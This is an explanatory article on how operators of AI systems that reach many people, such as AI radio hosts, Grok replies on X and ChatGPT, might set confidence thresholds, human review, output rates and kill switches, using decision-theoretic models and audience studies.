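# Scaling caution to audience size in AI systems that broadcast to many people

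## Broadcasting by AI systems and the three thresholds

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems host radio programmes, post from public accounts, push alerts to phones, or give much the same answer to millions of people who ask the same thing. An *AI broadcaster* is an AI system whose single output goes to many people. The *reach* of an output is the number of people exposed to it, whether or not they asked for it. Whoever runs an AI broadcaster has to decide how likely it must be that a message is correct before it goes out, how much the system may do before it needs a person's approval, and how fast it may publish. It is an open question whether these choices should depend on the size of the audience.

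Radio stations have used automation for decades, but the older systems played what a person had scheduled. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay on AI radio written with help from ChatGPT, says the recent change is in who has the authority to decide. A producer used to ask for the next weather break. Now an AI agent, meaning software that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, can decide that a weather break is due, write it, voice it, put it on air and then check whether listeners stayed.

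### Three ways of reaching many people

The most familiar form of broadcasting sends one message to many people, as radio, push alerts and public posts do. Grok, xAI's chatbot, broadcasts this way when it replies in public on the social network X, where people other than the one who asked can read the answer. In June 2026 SpaceX published user figures for both services in an S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. By Social Media Today's reading of that filing, X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. Grok's AI features had about 117 million on 31 March, up from about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). The X figure counts people who might come across a Grok reply, and the Grok figure counts people who used Grok directly. Neither measures how many people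 read a single reply, which may be a handful or several million.

Audiences for AI radio vary just as widely. The startup Andon Labs gave four AI models a station each, with full control of programming and money, as The Decoder reported in *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. The most popular station drew about 11,200 hours of listening between 14 May and 7 July 2026, an average of eight or nine listeners at any moment. Australian commercial stations, by comparison, reach 12.8 million people a week in five cities, according to the September 2026 count in Commercial Radio & Audio's *It’s on for young and old as commercial radio reaches 12.8 million* (2026). The experiment's small audience is not typical of all AI voices, since an AI presenter on an established station has that station's listeners from the first day. Shimabukuro also describes an AI host in the afternoon slot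 of Loop, a national FM station in Finland.

The second way to broadcast is for one model to hold many private conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the largest case with recent figures. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion users in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り*, the Japanese edition of its recap of that day's developer conference. On 3 December, DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The count probably overstates the number of people. In a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can be counted twice. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI used the same method for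 the current figure.

ChatGPT users can all receive the same mistake, even if each sees different words. If a model has learned a wrong dose for a common medicine, it may give that dose to everyone who asks. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that reaches many people together because they receive the same message or answers from the same model. Anyone who tunes in to a radio station, including its staff, can hear a shared error, but a person in a private conversation with a model sees only one answer and can't know that thousands of others got it too. The audience can also grow while the rule on caution stays the same. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. A rule that OpenAI chose that month would have applied to about a third more users by the autumn.

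An agent can also reach many people by sending each of them a separate message. Given an email account and a list of 5,000 customers, it could write 5,000 different letters, and one false belief about a refund policy could appear in all of them. Persistent agents make this work easier to delegate. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched *dots*, which Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes as agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. The nearest figure for their scale is again ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, but that is the number of people to whom OpenAI could offer a dot, not the number of dots in use. It is also a poor measure of reach, which depends on who receives the messages, because it leaves out recipients who never signed up for anything. OpenAI treats sending itself as a hazard. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI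 (2025) gives sending an email as an example of an act that is hard or impossible to reverse, and asks for extra care with it.

One system can do all of this in an afternoon. Andon's agents talked on air, replied to people on X and took telephone calls.

### Confidence, autonomy and output rate

Suppose an AI host is on air at a local station at three in the morning. In its news feed, it reads a post from a local reporter's account saying that a fire at a chemical works has released chlorine and that people nearby should close their windows. The host has no second source, and its software estimates a 0.85 probability that the story is right.

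The *confidence threshold* is the minimum probability of being right that a message needs before the system publishes it. At a threshold of 0.80, the host reads the story at once, while at 0.95 it holds the story and looks for confirmation. Raising the threshold keeps more false stories off the air, but also more true ones. Suppose 100 stories score between 0.80 and 0.95, with an average of 0.88, and the scores are accurate, so 88 of the stories are true. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 stops the 12 false stories and stops or delays the 88 true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the false stories are and how much the true ones matter.

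The thresholds assume accurate scores, which is a large assumption. A threshold of 0.95 means little if only 70% of the stories that score 0.95 are true. Anyone who sets a threshold has to check past scores against what happened. This is hard to do for breaking news because the most important stories are rare and unlike one another.

When a score is low, the system can ask a person to check the item instead of staying silent. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security methods for agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a working cycle in which the agent takes in information, plans, acts, reviews the result and learns from it. They write that the agent should arrange for human confirmation at the review stage when its confidence drops. For the chlorine story, the host would message the duty producer.

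The *autonomy level* is how much the system may publish or do before a person must approve it. This already varies widely in radio. According to Shimabukuro, Google's Gemini model drafts the scripts for Radio Tel Aviv's AI host, Odelia, and a person reviews and edits them before other software produces the voice. Andon's agents had no such reviewer. Some stations fall in between, with an AI host presenting whole shifts while people supervise the programming.

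If the station lowers the autonomy level for the chlorine story, a producer sees it before it airs. The producer can telephone the fire service, which the host may be unable to do, and may know that the works closed last year. But approval may take a long time at three in the morning, and if nobody answers, the story cannot air until the morning shift. Raising the autonomy level removes both the delay and the check. The station could also set different levels for different tasks, letting the host introduce songs freely but requiring approval for any report of danger to life. Qi and colleagues list the parts that such an arrangement needs: permission gates, which block certain actions until some condition holds, and channels through which a person can receive alerts, give approval or take over.

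The *output rate* is the number of messages published per unit of time. HIPTHER.FM, an internet station that covers the gaming and technology industries, turns headlines into a synthetic-voice bulletin every hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, or thirteen a day. The chlorine host could read its story once an hour or every five minutes. At a higher rate, more of the people who tune in and out during the night hear the warning, whether or not it is true.

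A low rate also slows corrections, so it is not simply the cautious choice. Listeners to Andon's most popular station stayed for 18.5 minutes on average. With visits of that length, an item read once an hour would reach at most about three in ten of them, and many who heard a false report would have left before an hourly bulletin could correct it.

People sometimes call all of these settings thresholds, although only the first is a probability that a message must clear. The settings can partly substitute for one another. A station with a producer always at the desk can use a lower confidence threshold because the producer provides a second check. An unattended station can rely only on the score and the rate.

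### Rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

The settings above govern messages before they go out. Operators also need some way to contain a fault that has already got through. How much damage it can do depends largely on *exposure before stop*, which is the output rate, times the audience per message, times the time from the start of the fault to the halt. Let the chlorine story be false, and let the host read it every five minutes to 10,000 listeners until somebody stops it two hours later. That is 12 readings an hour × 10,000 listeners × 2 hours, or 240,000 exposures. (These are exposures and not people, since a listener who stays for an hour hears the story a dozen times.)

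A *rate limit* is a fixed cap on how many messages the system may publish in a period. If the station allows three news items an hour, the same two-hour fault produces 60,000 exposures instead of 240,000. The cap always applies, so it works even if nobody notices the fault. But it does not distinguish true messages from false ones. The first false reading still gets published, and if the chlorine is real, the cap holds back the update that the wind has changed.

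A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that pauses output when a measured signal crosses a limit, and sets conditions for resuming. For the radio host, the signal might be the number of listeners who report an error within ten minutes, or a conflict between the host's script and the fire service's feed. If the breaker halts the news after twenty minutes, exposure falls to 40,000, and the music can continue. The condition for resuming might be a producer's approval. How well a breaker works depends on the signal. A breaker triggered by complaints will miss a plausible falsehood that nobody complains about, and it may halt a true warning because frightened listeners send the station many messages. The second mistake is a *false trip*, a halt when nothing was wrong.

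A *kill switch* is a control that lets a person or program stop all output at once. It is the bluntest of these tools and requires the least from its designers, who do not need to foresee what kind of fault will occur. If a person controls the switch, that person must be awake, notice the fault and be willing to take the station off the air. In the example above, a producer who uses the switch after two hours prevents further exposures, but not the 240,000 that have already occurred. A kill switch also has no built-in rule for restarting output, so somebody must decide when that is safe.

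*Staged release* changes the audience per message, the remaining term in the product, which the measures above do not affect. A new message, model or setting goes to a small audience first, and to a larger one only if no fault appears. This suits software and streaming stations that can send different versions to different cities, but not a single FM transmitter, which sends the same programme to everyone in range.

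The circuit breakers described here sit outside the model and pause what it publishes. They would work the same way on a human presenter's microphone. Researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a technique that changes the model itself, altering its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) to interrupt harmful text as it forms.

### Errors and silence

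A false broadcast can do more harm when more people hear it, which is a reason for more caution with a larger audience. If the chlorine story is false, a station with 1,000 listeners frightens 1,000 people, while a station with a million may jam the roads and the emergency lines. OpenAI's Model Spec reflects this kind of concern. It lists among its risks damaging falsehoods about a person that social media may amplify, and it treats a system in contact with "hundreds of millions of users" as having potential for harm.

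But if the story is true, the same million people are breathing chlorine while the host waits for a second source. Withholding or delaying a warning also affects the whole audience, but the victims are harder to count because no recording exists of a warning that was never broadcast. The Model Spec addresses this risk by committing OpenAI to easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products. It also directs models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Those rules are mostly prohibitions, and the default makes sense for a request to do something dangerous, but it would be a bad rule for a station with an unconfirmed warning, where doing nothing can cause more harm than broadcasting it.

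A large audience is not by itself a reason to say less. If the harm of a false report and the harm of a missing one both grow in proportion to the number of listeners, the number cancels out, and the same threshold is right for 1,000 people and for a million. Treating the larger station differently is justified only if some effect grows faster or slower than the audience, such as the traffic jam, which 1,000 drivers scattered across a city would never cause.

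## When a larger audience changes the right decision

### Why audience size usually cancels

Let p be the probability that a message is right. If it is right, each listener gains a benefit B from hearing it, and if it is wrong, each listener suffers a loss L. Silence counts as zero, so the cost of withholding a true message is the benefit that listeners miss. On average, publishing to N listeners is worth

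N × [pB − (1 − p)L]

which is positive whenever p is greater than L / (B + L). If a false report costs a listener four times what a true one is worth, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. N multiplies everything in the brackets, so it changes how much is at stake but not whether publishing beats silence.

The ratio of L to B matters much more. Suppose closing the windows in time does 10 units of good for someone near a chlorine leak, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 0.09, so a host who is 85% sure should read the warning at once. Within the same hour, that host could hear a rumour that a local doctor has lost her licence. Broadcasting it might do fifty times as much harm if it is false as good if it is true, which puts its threshold at 0.98.

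Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied it in 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, describes the rule in terms of the penalties for a correct answer, an error and declining, with the last somewhere between the other two. If these penalties are 0, 1 and c respectively, the system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, it is enough to establish that the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. For a broadcaster, c is B / (B + L), which gives the same threshold as before.

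The rule also appears in work on false statements by language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer test questions only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, so at a target of 0.9 a mistake loses 9. They note that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A broadcaster is better placed to estimate that harm than the developer of a general model, since it knows the programme and roughly who is listening.

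The model's behaviour still has to change with the stated confidence target. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier training methods that penalise errors build in one fixed level of risk tolerance, and an earlier attempt to put the target in the prompt did not make behaviour vary with the target. The 2026 method trains models to adjust when they answer and when they abstain as the target changes. If a model can't do this, a station that wants a target of 0.09 for gas leaks and 0.98 for accusations has to apply those cut-offs outside the model.

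Whatever the size of the station, Chow's rule is optimal only if the scores are true probabilities. When a system estimates them from data, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from measured rates of correct and false detections instead. They also describe systems with several local thresholds, for cases where the scores are more accurate for some kinds of input than for others.

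### Checks with a fixed cost

Some costs do not grow with the audience, and the plainest is the cost of checking. A producer who spends half an hour on the telephone costs the station the same whether ten people are listening or a million, while the harm that the call prevents grows with the audience. If a check costs c and catches a share d of errors, it pays when

N(1 − p)dL > c.

Suppose the error rate is 2%, each error costs each listener $0.50, and a producer's check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $0.50, or $0.008, per listener, so it covers its cost at 2,500 listeners. The station would spend $20 to prevent $2 of harm with 250 listeners, or $8,000 of harm with a million.

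The same formula gives the confidence at which a station can run a story without checking it, which is 0.98 for 2,500 listeners and 0.99995 for a million. Having a producer also lets a station use weaker stories. Suppose a true story is worth $0.125 to each listener, which again makes the ordinary threshold 0.80. At a confidence of 0.60, a station without a producer must drop the story, while a station with one can check it and run it if it holds up. The table gives the best course for each audience, assuming that the producer never rejects a true story and causes no delay.

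| Listeners | Drop the story | Ask the producer | Publish without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | below 0.80 | never | above 0.80 |
| 2,500 | below 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| 25,000 | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.99995 | above 0.99995 |

If a story starts with a confidence of 0.44 and passes the producer's check, its confidence rises to about 0.80, because the producer would have caught four in five false stories. The confidence threshold for airing a story therefore stays at 0.80 in every row. A larger audience widens the range of stories that a person should check before they air.

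The error rate in the last row is also too low for anyone to verify. To be 95% sure that a system's error rate is below 0.00005, an operator would need about 60,000 past messages with no errors, or nearly seven years of hourly bulletins. In practice, the table implies that when the audience is very large, a person should review every message that isn't urgent.

Delay harms every listener, so its total harm grows with audience size, just as the benefit of checking does. If waiting costs each listener more than the $0.008 that the check saves, checking does net harm at every audience size, and the most harm at the largest station. A big audience therefore justifies spending more money on a check, for example on a second producer for the night shift, but not making people wait longer.

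Each chatbot answer reaches one person, and on these figures checking a single answer is worth less than a cent. But the developer can pay once to test the model, and everyone who later uses it benefits.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which the check is a clinical trial and the audience is everyone who will receive the treatment. Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, considered two treatments for haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder, and assumed that a trial would cost $1 million plus $5,000 per participant. If fewer than about 3,000 patients stood to benefit, it was best to skip the trial and approve the new treatment on existing evidence. Above that number, the best trial size grew with the number of patients.

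For 4,000 patients, the best trial had 46 participants, while a conventional design would have needed 268. Since the trial would enrol only one in five new patients, 1,340 of the 4,000 would have needed treatment before the larger trial was complete. Pearce and colleagues estimated that the extra checking would have reduced the expected gain from $141 million to $109 million.

In their model too, the approval cut-off for a trial of a given size does not depend on N, the number of future patients. The cut-off gets stricter as the population grows only because larger populations justify larger trials. In a large trial, even a trivial improvement is statistically significant, but the new treatment must improve health by enough to cover its extra cost.

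In the trials that Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, the best sample size grows with the square root of the patient population once that population is large, so a hundred times as many patients justify a trial ten times as big. After the trial, the doctors choose the treatment with the higher expected gain, however many patients are waiting. If fact-checking has similar diminishing returns, a station with a hundred times the listeners should do perhaps ten times as much checking on each story.

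### Harm that grows faster than the audience

A false report that a bank is failing does little damage if 1% of depositors withdraw their money, because the bank can pay them. If 30% do, the bank may fail, and people who never heard the report lose money too. The harm per listener rises with the number of listeners because each withdrawal leaves the bank less able to pay everyone else.

Let the total loss from a false message be L × Nᵃ, with a greater than 1, while the total benefit of a true one is still B × N. Publishing now requires the odds, p / (1 − p), to be greater than

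(L/B) × Nᵃ⁻¹.

With L/B = 4 and a = 1.2, the required odds for one listener are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. They rise to 10 to 1 (0.91) for a hundred listeners and 63 to 1 (0.98) for a million. An exponent of 1.2 is fairly mild, since doubling the audience multiplies the harm by 2.3 instead of 2.

The threshold depends heavily on the exponent, which is hard to measure. At a million listeners, an exponent of 1.1 gives a threshold of 0.94 and an exponent of 1.3 gives 0.996, so the tolerable error rate differs by a factor of fifteen. Harm may also not grow smoothly with audience size. Roads absorb extra cars quite well until they are full, so a false evacuation order might do ordinary harm up to some audience size and far more beyond it. Where the listeners live can matter more than how many there are, for example if a thousand of them drive onto the same bridge.

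Many errors, such as a wrong football score, affect each listener separately and have no crowd effect. The same is true of a wrong dose for a common medicine, unless it harms enough people to fill the hospitals. It makes more sense to set the exponent by the kind of message than by the station, with a higher threshold for any message that could send many people to the same place or make them withdraw money at the same time.

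Benefits can also grow faster than the audience. Someone who hears a flood warning may wake a neighbour who missed it, and during an outbreak each person who stays at home protects others. If the total benefit is B × Nᵇ, the required odds become (L/B) × Nᵃ⁻ᵇ, so audience size affects them only through the difference between the exponents and cancels out when the exponents are equal. With a = 1, b = 1.2 and the same L/B of 4, the probability threshold falls from 0.80 for one listener to 0.61 for a hundred and 0.20 for a million. On these assumptions, a national broadcaster should air a warning that a village station should hold.

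This symmetry is easy to overlook because the crowd effects of a false message make news, while those of a true one are harder to notice when the emergency goes well. An operator who accounts for the panic a false message could cause should also account for the help neighbours may give each other after a true one.

### One error for everyone

Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time and has a million users. If it errs independently for each user, it misleads 10,000 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the total nearly always falls between 9,700 and 10,300. If all the users receive the same message, it has a 1% chance of misleading all of them and otherwise misleads nobody. The average is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 99,500.

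A chatbot probably falls between these extremes, since its answers to different people are related but not identical. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two users' errors raises the standard deviation to about 9,950, a hundred times what it would be if errors were independent.

An operator who only wants to minimise the average number of people misled has no reason to care how widely that number could vary. The spread matters to someone who would rather harm 10,000 people for certain than take a 1% chance of harming a million. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this preference catastrophe aversion and define it as favouring a narrower spread of losses when the average is the same. ICSI, a French institute for industrial safety, illustrates the question by comparing one major accident that kills many people with many small accidents that each kill one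 person, where the total number of deaths is the same.

Some regulators do have this aversion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the Dutch limits on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident: 1 in 100,000 for one that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred, and 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the limit on expected deaths falls tenfold.

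One argument for such rules is that large disasters overwhelm the services that would limit the damage. That is a good reason for caution, but it is the same crowd effect as in the bank and bridge examples. With an exponent of 1.2, a shared error already does about 2.5 times the expected harm of independent ones. If an estimate includes that harm, a further penalty for overwhelmed services would count it twice.

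Irreversibility is a better argument, because one very large mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it and change course, as a society can after a thousand small ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. Few broadcasting errors are of that kind, though a false report of a missile launch might be.

The case against aversion starts from the victims. Someone who takes the wrong dose is no worse off because a million others took it too, and narrowing the spread can mean accepting more victims. An operator who prefers a system with independent errors at 1.2% to one with shared errors at 1% is choosing to mislead 2,000 more people on average. Nor is it clear that the public wants this. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence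 against catastrophe aversion than for it. (Such studies show what people prefer, which may not be what a regulator ought to do.)

Existing rules also give little guidance on how averse to be. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch rule uses an exponent of 2. If it were applied to broadcasting, a station with a million listeners would need odds of 4 million to 1 before reading an ordinary news item, so it would have to stop reading the news.

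For most messages, then, the case for extra caution about shared errors looks weak once we account for crowd effects. Shared errors even have the advantage that one correction can address all of them, while ten thousand unrelated mistakes in private conversations would each need their own.

### Corrections that miss people

A correction reduces the loss from a false message only for the people it reaches. If it reaches a share r of those who heard the error and halves the loss for each of them, the average loss is L(1 − r/2). If r is the same for every audience, corrections lower the threshold equally for all stations, and N still cancels.

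However, the share of the audience that a correction reaches may well fall as a message spreads. A local station's regular listeners have a fair chance of hearing it correct itself the next morning, but people who see a screenshot of a public post don't see the correction underneath it. If the uncorrected loss is four times the benefit, a correction that reaches 80% of the audience lowers the threshold to 0.71, and one that reaches 10% lowers it only to 0.79. Wide reach therefore calls for more confidence here, but the effect is small compared with that of a crowd.

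A correction also has to arrive in time, because it undoes nothing if listeners have already driven out of the city. Large audiences have some advantage here because more people can notice a mistake. If one listener in a thousand would report an error within ten minutes, a station with 100 listeners has about a 10% chance of hearing from anyone in that time, and a station with 10,000 is almost certain to. The operator still needs a way to receive the reports and somebody or something to act on them.

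Until a station finds an error, every repetition adds to the number of people who need the correction. If the station is slow to find its errors, lowering its output rate may be easier than raising its confidence threshold.

### Reach that nobody knows in advance

A radio station knows roughly how many people are listening when it reads a story, but the audience for an AI system's post on a social network is unknown when the system publishes it. Most posts reach few people and a handful reach millions, so the average audience is a poor estimate of how many people will see a particular post.

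Suppose that 99 posts in 100 reach 100 people and the other one reaches a million. The average reach is about 10,100, well above the 2,500 at which the $20 check pays for itself, so checking every post is worthwhile on average. Yet 99 of every 100 checks spend $20 to prevent 80 cents of harm. (Stallard and colleagues also consider a patient population of unknown size, and the best trial then grows with the square root of the expected size.)

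Whether to check every post beforehand or wait to see which ones become popular depends on how fast posts spread compared with how fast people can check them. If the check is quick, waiting is better. A producer who checks only posts that pass 1,000 views examines one in a hundred and still prevents nearly all the harm, so the net gain rises from about $61 per post to about $80. But if the popular post gains half a million views before the producer finishes checking it, the net gain from waiting drops to about $40, and checking everything beforehand would have been better.

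*Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) presents Curb, an algorithm for managing this trade-off. It is designed for networks where users can flag a story as false and the company sends some stories to outside fact-checkers. Waiting for more flags gives the company better evidence, but it also lets more people see an unchecked story.

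Curb gives each story a checking rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that the network sends it to the fact-checkers. This rate is proportional to the product of how fast people are seeing the story and an estimate of how likely it is to be false. The estimate rises when users flag the story and falls when they scroll past. If two stories have the same estimate and one is spreading ten times as fast, its checking rate is ten times as high.

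Kim and colleagues write that the algorithm can therefore be "more cautious with viral stories even if the evidence of misinformation is weak". In their main simulation, users flagged 30% of their exposures to fake stories and 1% of their exposures to genuine ones. With those settings, if 15% of stories are fake, a story that 30% of viewers have flagged gets a checking rate only about 2.8 times that of an equally fast story that 1% have flagged, so a difference in speed can outweigh the evidence. That 2.8-fold difference seems too small. With a thousand viewers, a 30% flag rate would be close to proof that the story was fake, but the formula treats each exposure separately and estimates the probability at about one in three.

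The researchers tested Curb on 46 stories from Twitter and 156 from Weibo, a Chinese network. Thirty of these stories were fake. Curb did about as well as a version that knew the true flagging rates, and in most cases better than rules that used only flags or only exposures. In the researchers' examples, Curb, unlike the simpler rules, stopped false stories before they went viral.

These results are encouraging for the principle, but they are weak evidence about the cases that matter most here. Neither dataset recorded who saw the stories or flagged them, so the researchers simulated both. They assumed that fact-checkers reach a verdict instantly, and they excluded any story that users had posted or shared more than 3,000 times, which removed the runaway stories that make reach so hard to predict. The model also assumes that harm grows faster than linearly with exposure, because it penalizes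 misinformation by the square of the rate at which people see it. The tests provide no evidence for this assumption.

An operator could still use the idea for public posts, but it would not help with push alerts, which reach nearly everyone within moments and leave no time to watch the audience grow.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

In the chlorine story, the warning has a 0.85 probability of being true, with a benefit of 10 if it is true and a loss of 1 if it is false. If the producer catches 80% of false stories, checking prevents an average loss of 0.15 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.12 per listener. If the check takes ten minutes and the delay halves the value of a true warning, checking also reduces the average benefit by 0.85 × 5, or 4.25 per listener, about 35 times as much as the loss it prevents. For a station with a million listeners, the totals are a million times these figures, so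 it has more reason than a small station to skip the check because more people would benefit from a prompt warning.

False alarms teach people to ignore alarms, and L should include that loss of trust. But even if this raised L from 1 to 10, the threshold would be only 0.50, still well below 0.85. Silence would be the better choice only if the loss of trust made a false alarm more than five times as bad as a true warning is good.

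An AI radio host can also choose a middle course between broadcasting a claim as fact and staying silent. It can hedge and leave out details, which Kalai and colleagues mention as ways to signal uncertainty. For example, it can tell listeners that there is an unconfirmed report of a gas leak, that closing the windows is a sensible precaution, and that the station is calling the fire service. This wording reduces the harm if the report is false and keeps most of the benefit if it is true, without delaying the warning.

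### Which setting each effect changes

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes and rest on different measures, such as where an operator deploys a system and how autonomous it is. The questions concerned advanced AI in general, but the same approach suits broadcasting, because reach does not affect all three settings in the same way.

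The confidence threshold should rise with audience size when harm grows faster than benefit, and fall when harm grows more slowly. It should also rise a little if corrections reach a smaller share of a larger audience. An operator who especially wants to avoid large losses would raise it further for errors shared across the audience.

Having a person check a story costs the same whatever the size of the audience, so a larger audience justifies giving the system less autonomy and checking more stories, provided that the checks don't delay them for listeners. When reach is unpredictable, the system's autonomy can change after publication. The system can post freely at first, then need a person's approval to keep a post up or repeat it once its views pass a set number.

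Late corrections are a reason to lower the output rate, since a pause between repetitions gives someone time to find the mistake. The pause should be longest where errors take longest to find, which may well be at the smallest stations. For an operator who is averse to shared errors, a slower rate helps only if the first message goes to part of the audience, because a mistake in a message sent to everyone can mislead them all before any pause begins.

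## How many people AI output reaches, and laws that count them

### Views of Grok's replies on X

Researchers can measure Grok's audiences on X unusually well because X counts each reply's impressions, the number of times it appears on a screen. Anyone can call on Grok by tagging it in a post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, the day X integrated the chatbot, to 28 May. They found 452,045 posts and kept 169,137 for which they could recover both the request and the reply. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Four in five requests came inside existing threads, typically hours after the thread began, when many readers had probably moved on.

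A median doesn't show how often a reply reaches a large audience. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 English-language conversations a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025 and rechecked 35,375 of Grok's replies after 48 hours. The median reply had 20 views and the mean was 147, so the less-viewed half of the replies drew at most 7% of all the views.

The sampled replies averaged 147 views, or about 5.2 million in total, so at most five of them can have passed a million. But Grok was writing about 8,500 English replies an hour, or some 19 million over the whole period. If one reply a day had passed a million views, a sample this small would have had only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them. A million views is therefore very rare for a single reply, but it could still happen every week. The Grok account can also reach large audiences when it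 starts a thread itself. A marketing video it posted on 27 August 2025 drew more than 78 million views.

These figures suggest that it is better to wait and see which replies spread than to check each one in advance. If a $20 check saves $0.008 per person reached, as assumed earlier, checking a reply with 147 views would save about $1.18, and less if some people viewed it twice. But at 8,500 replies an hour, Grok's English answers together drew roughly 30 million views a day. The same error could appear in thousands of threads without any one reply becoming popular enough to be checked, so an operator who watches only the view counts of single posts would miss it.

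*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,098,394 posts by Grok and its users, in 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, about 50 times the mean of 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found in *Asking Grok*, where the median was zero.

Most of the gap probably comes from sampling. Mei and colleagues sampled single replies across the day in proportion to Grok's use. Migliarini and colleagues searched for Grok's replies and then collected the surrounding threads, some of them thousands of posts long, so one busy thread could contribute many replies. They also dropped threads with fewer than two turns and warn that their method may favour active or controversial threads. Some of their posts may also have had more than 48 hours to collect likes.

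The single-reply samples are the better guide to the audience of a typical reply. The thread collection is more useful for studying threads that already have a crowd. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. So readers in busy threads notice Grok's answers nearly as much as human ones but argue with them less, which could mean that fewer people point out mistakes.

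### Fast answers and slow corrections

Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer, much less time than Community Notes, X's human correction system. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. Users who wanted Grok to verify a post asked after a median of six hours, so its answer typically arrived about 15 hours before a note would have. Of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about, only 635 (less than 1%) had a helpful note.

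Those notes correct the posts that users ask about, not Grok's answers. Still, they suggest how long a false answer might go uncorrected if volunteers had to correct it.

Many people use Grok as a fact-checker. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, they found that Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

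The professionals also disagreed with each other on some posts, so Grok was not necessarily wrong on all of the other 45.5%. A fairer measure is the gap of about ten points between Grok's rate of agreement with fact-checkers and a second human checker's. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often, at a rate that did not differ significantly from the human one, so the public bot's weaker result may come partly from how X deployed it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

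Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, the volunteer system on X that would catch its mistakes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch to project activity after it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to receive a helpful note, but that result concerns individual posts and would not reveal volunteers leaving Community Notes altogether.

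### How often models make the same mistake

Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, so users who asked both would often have seen them disagree. Other studies find much more overlap between different models, and the most overlap between copies of the same model.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models on Fermi estimation, which means working out rough figures for things that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Across questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Repeating a question averages out the random differences between answers but not their shared error, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to only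 about 1.1 independent answers.

A chatbot whose errors were this closely correlated would almost be broadcasting a single message to everyone who asked the same question. People word their questions differently, and a large model with web search may behave differently from a small one without it, so 0.906 is probably too high for a service like ChatGPT. But it is far above the correlation of 0.01 that was enough to make the number of people misled much less predictable in the earlier example.

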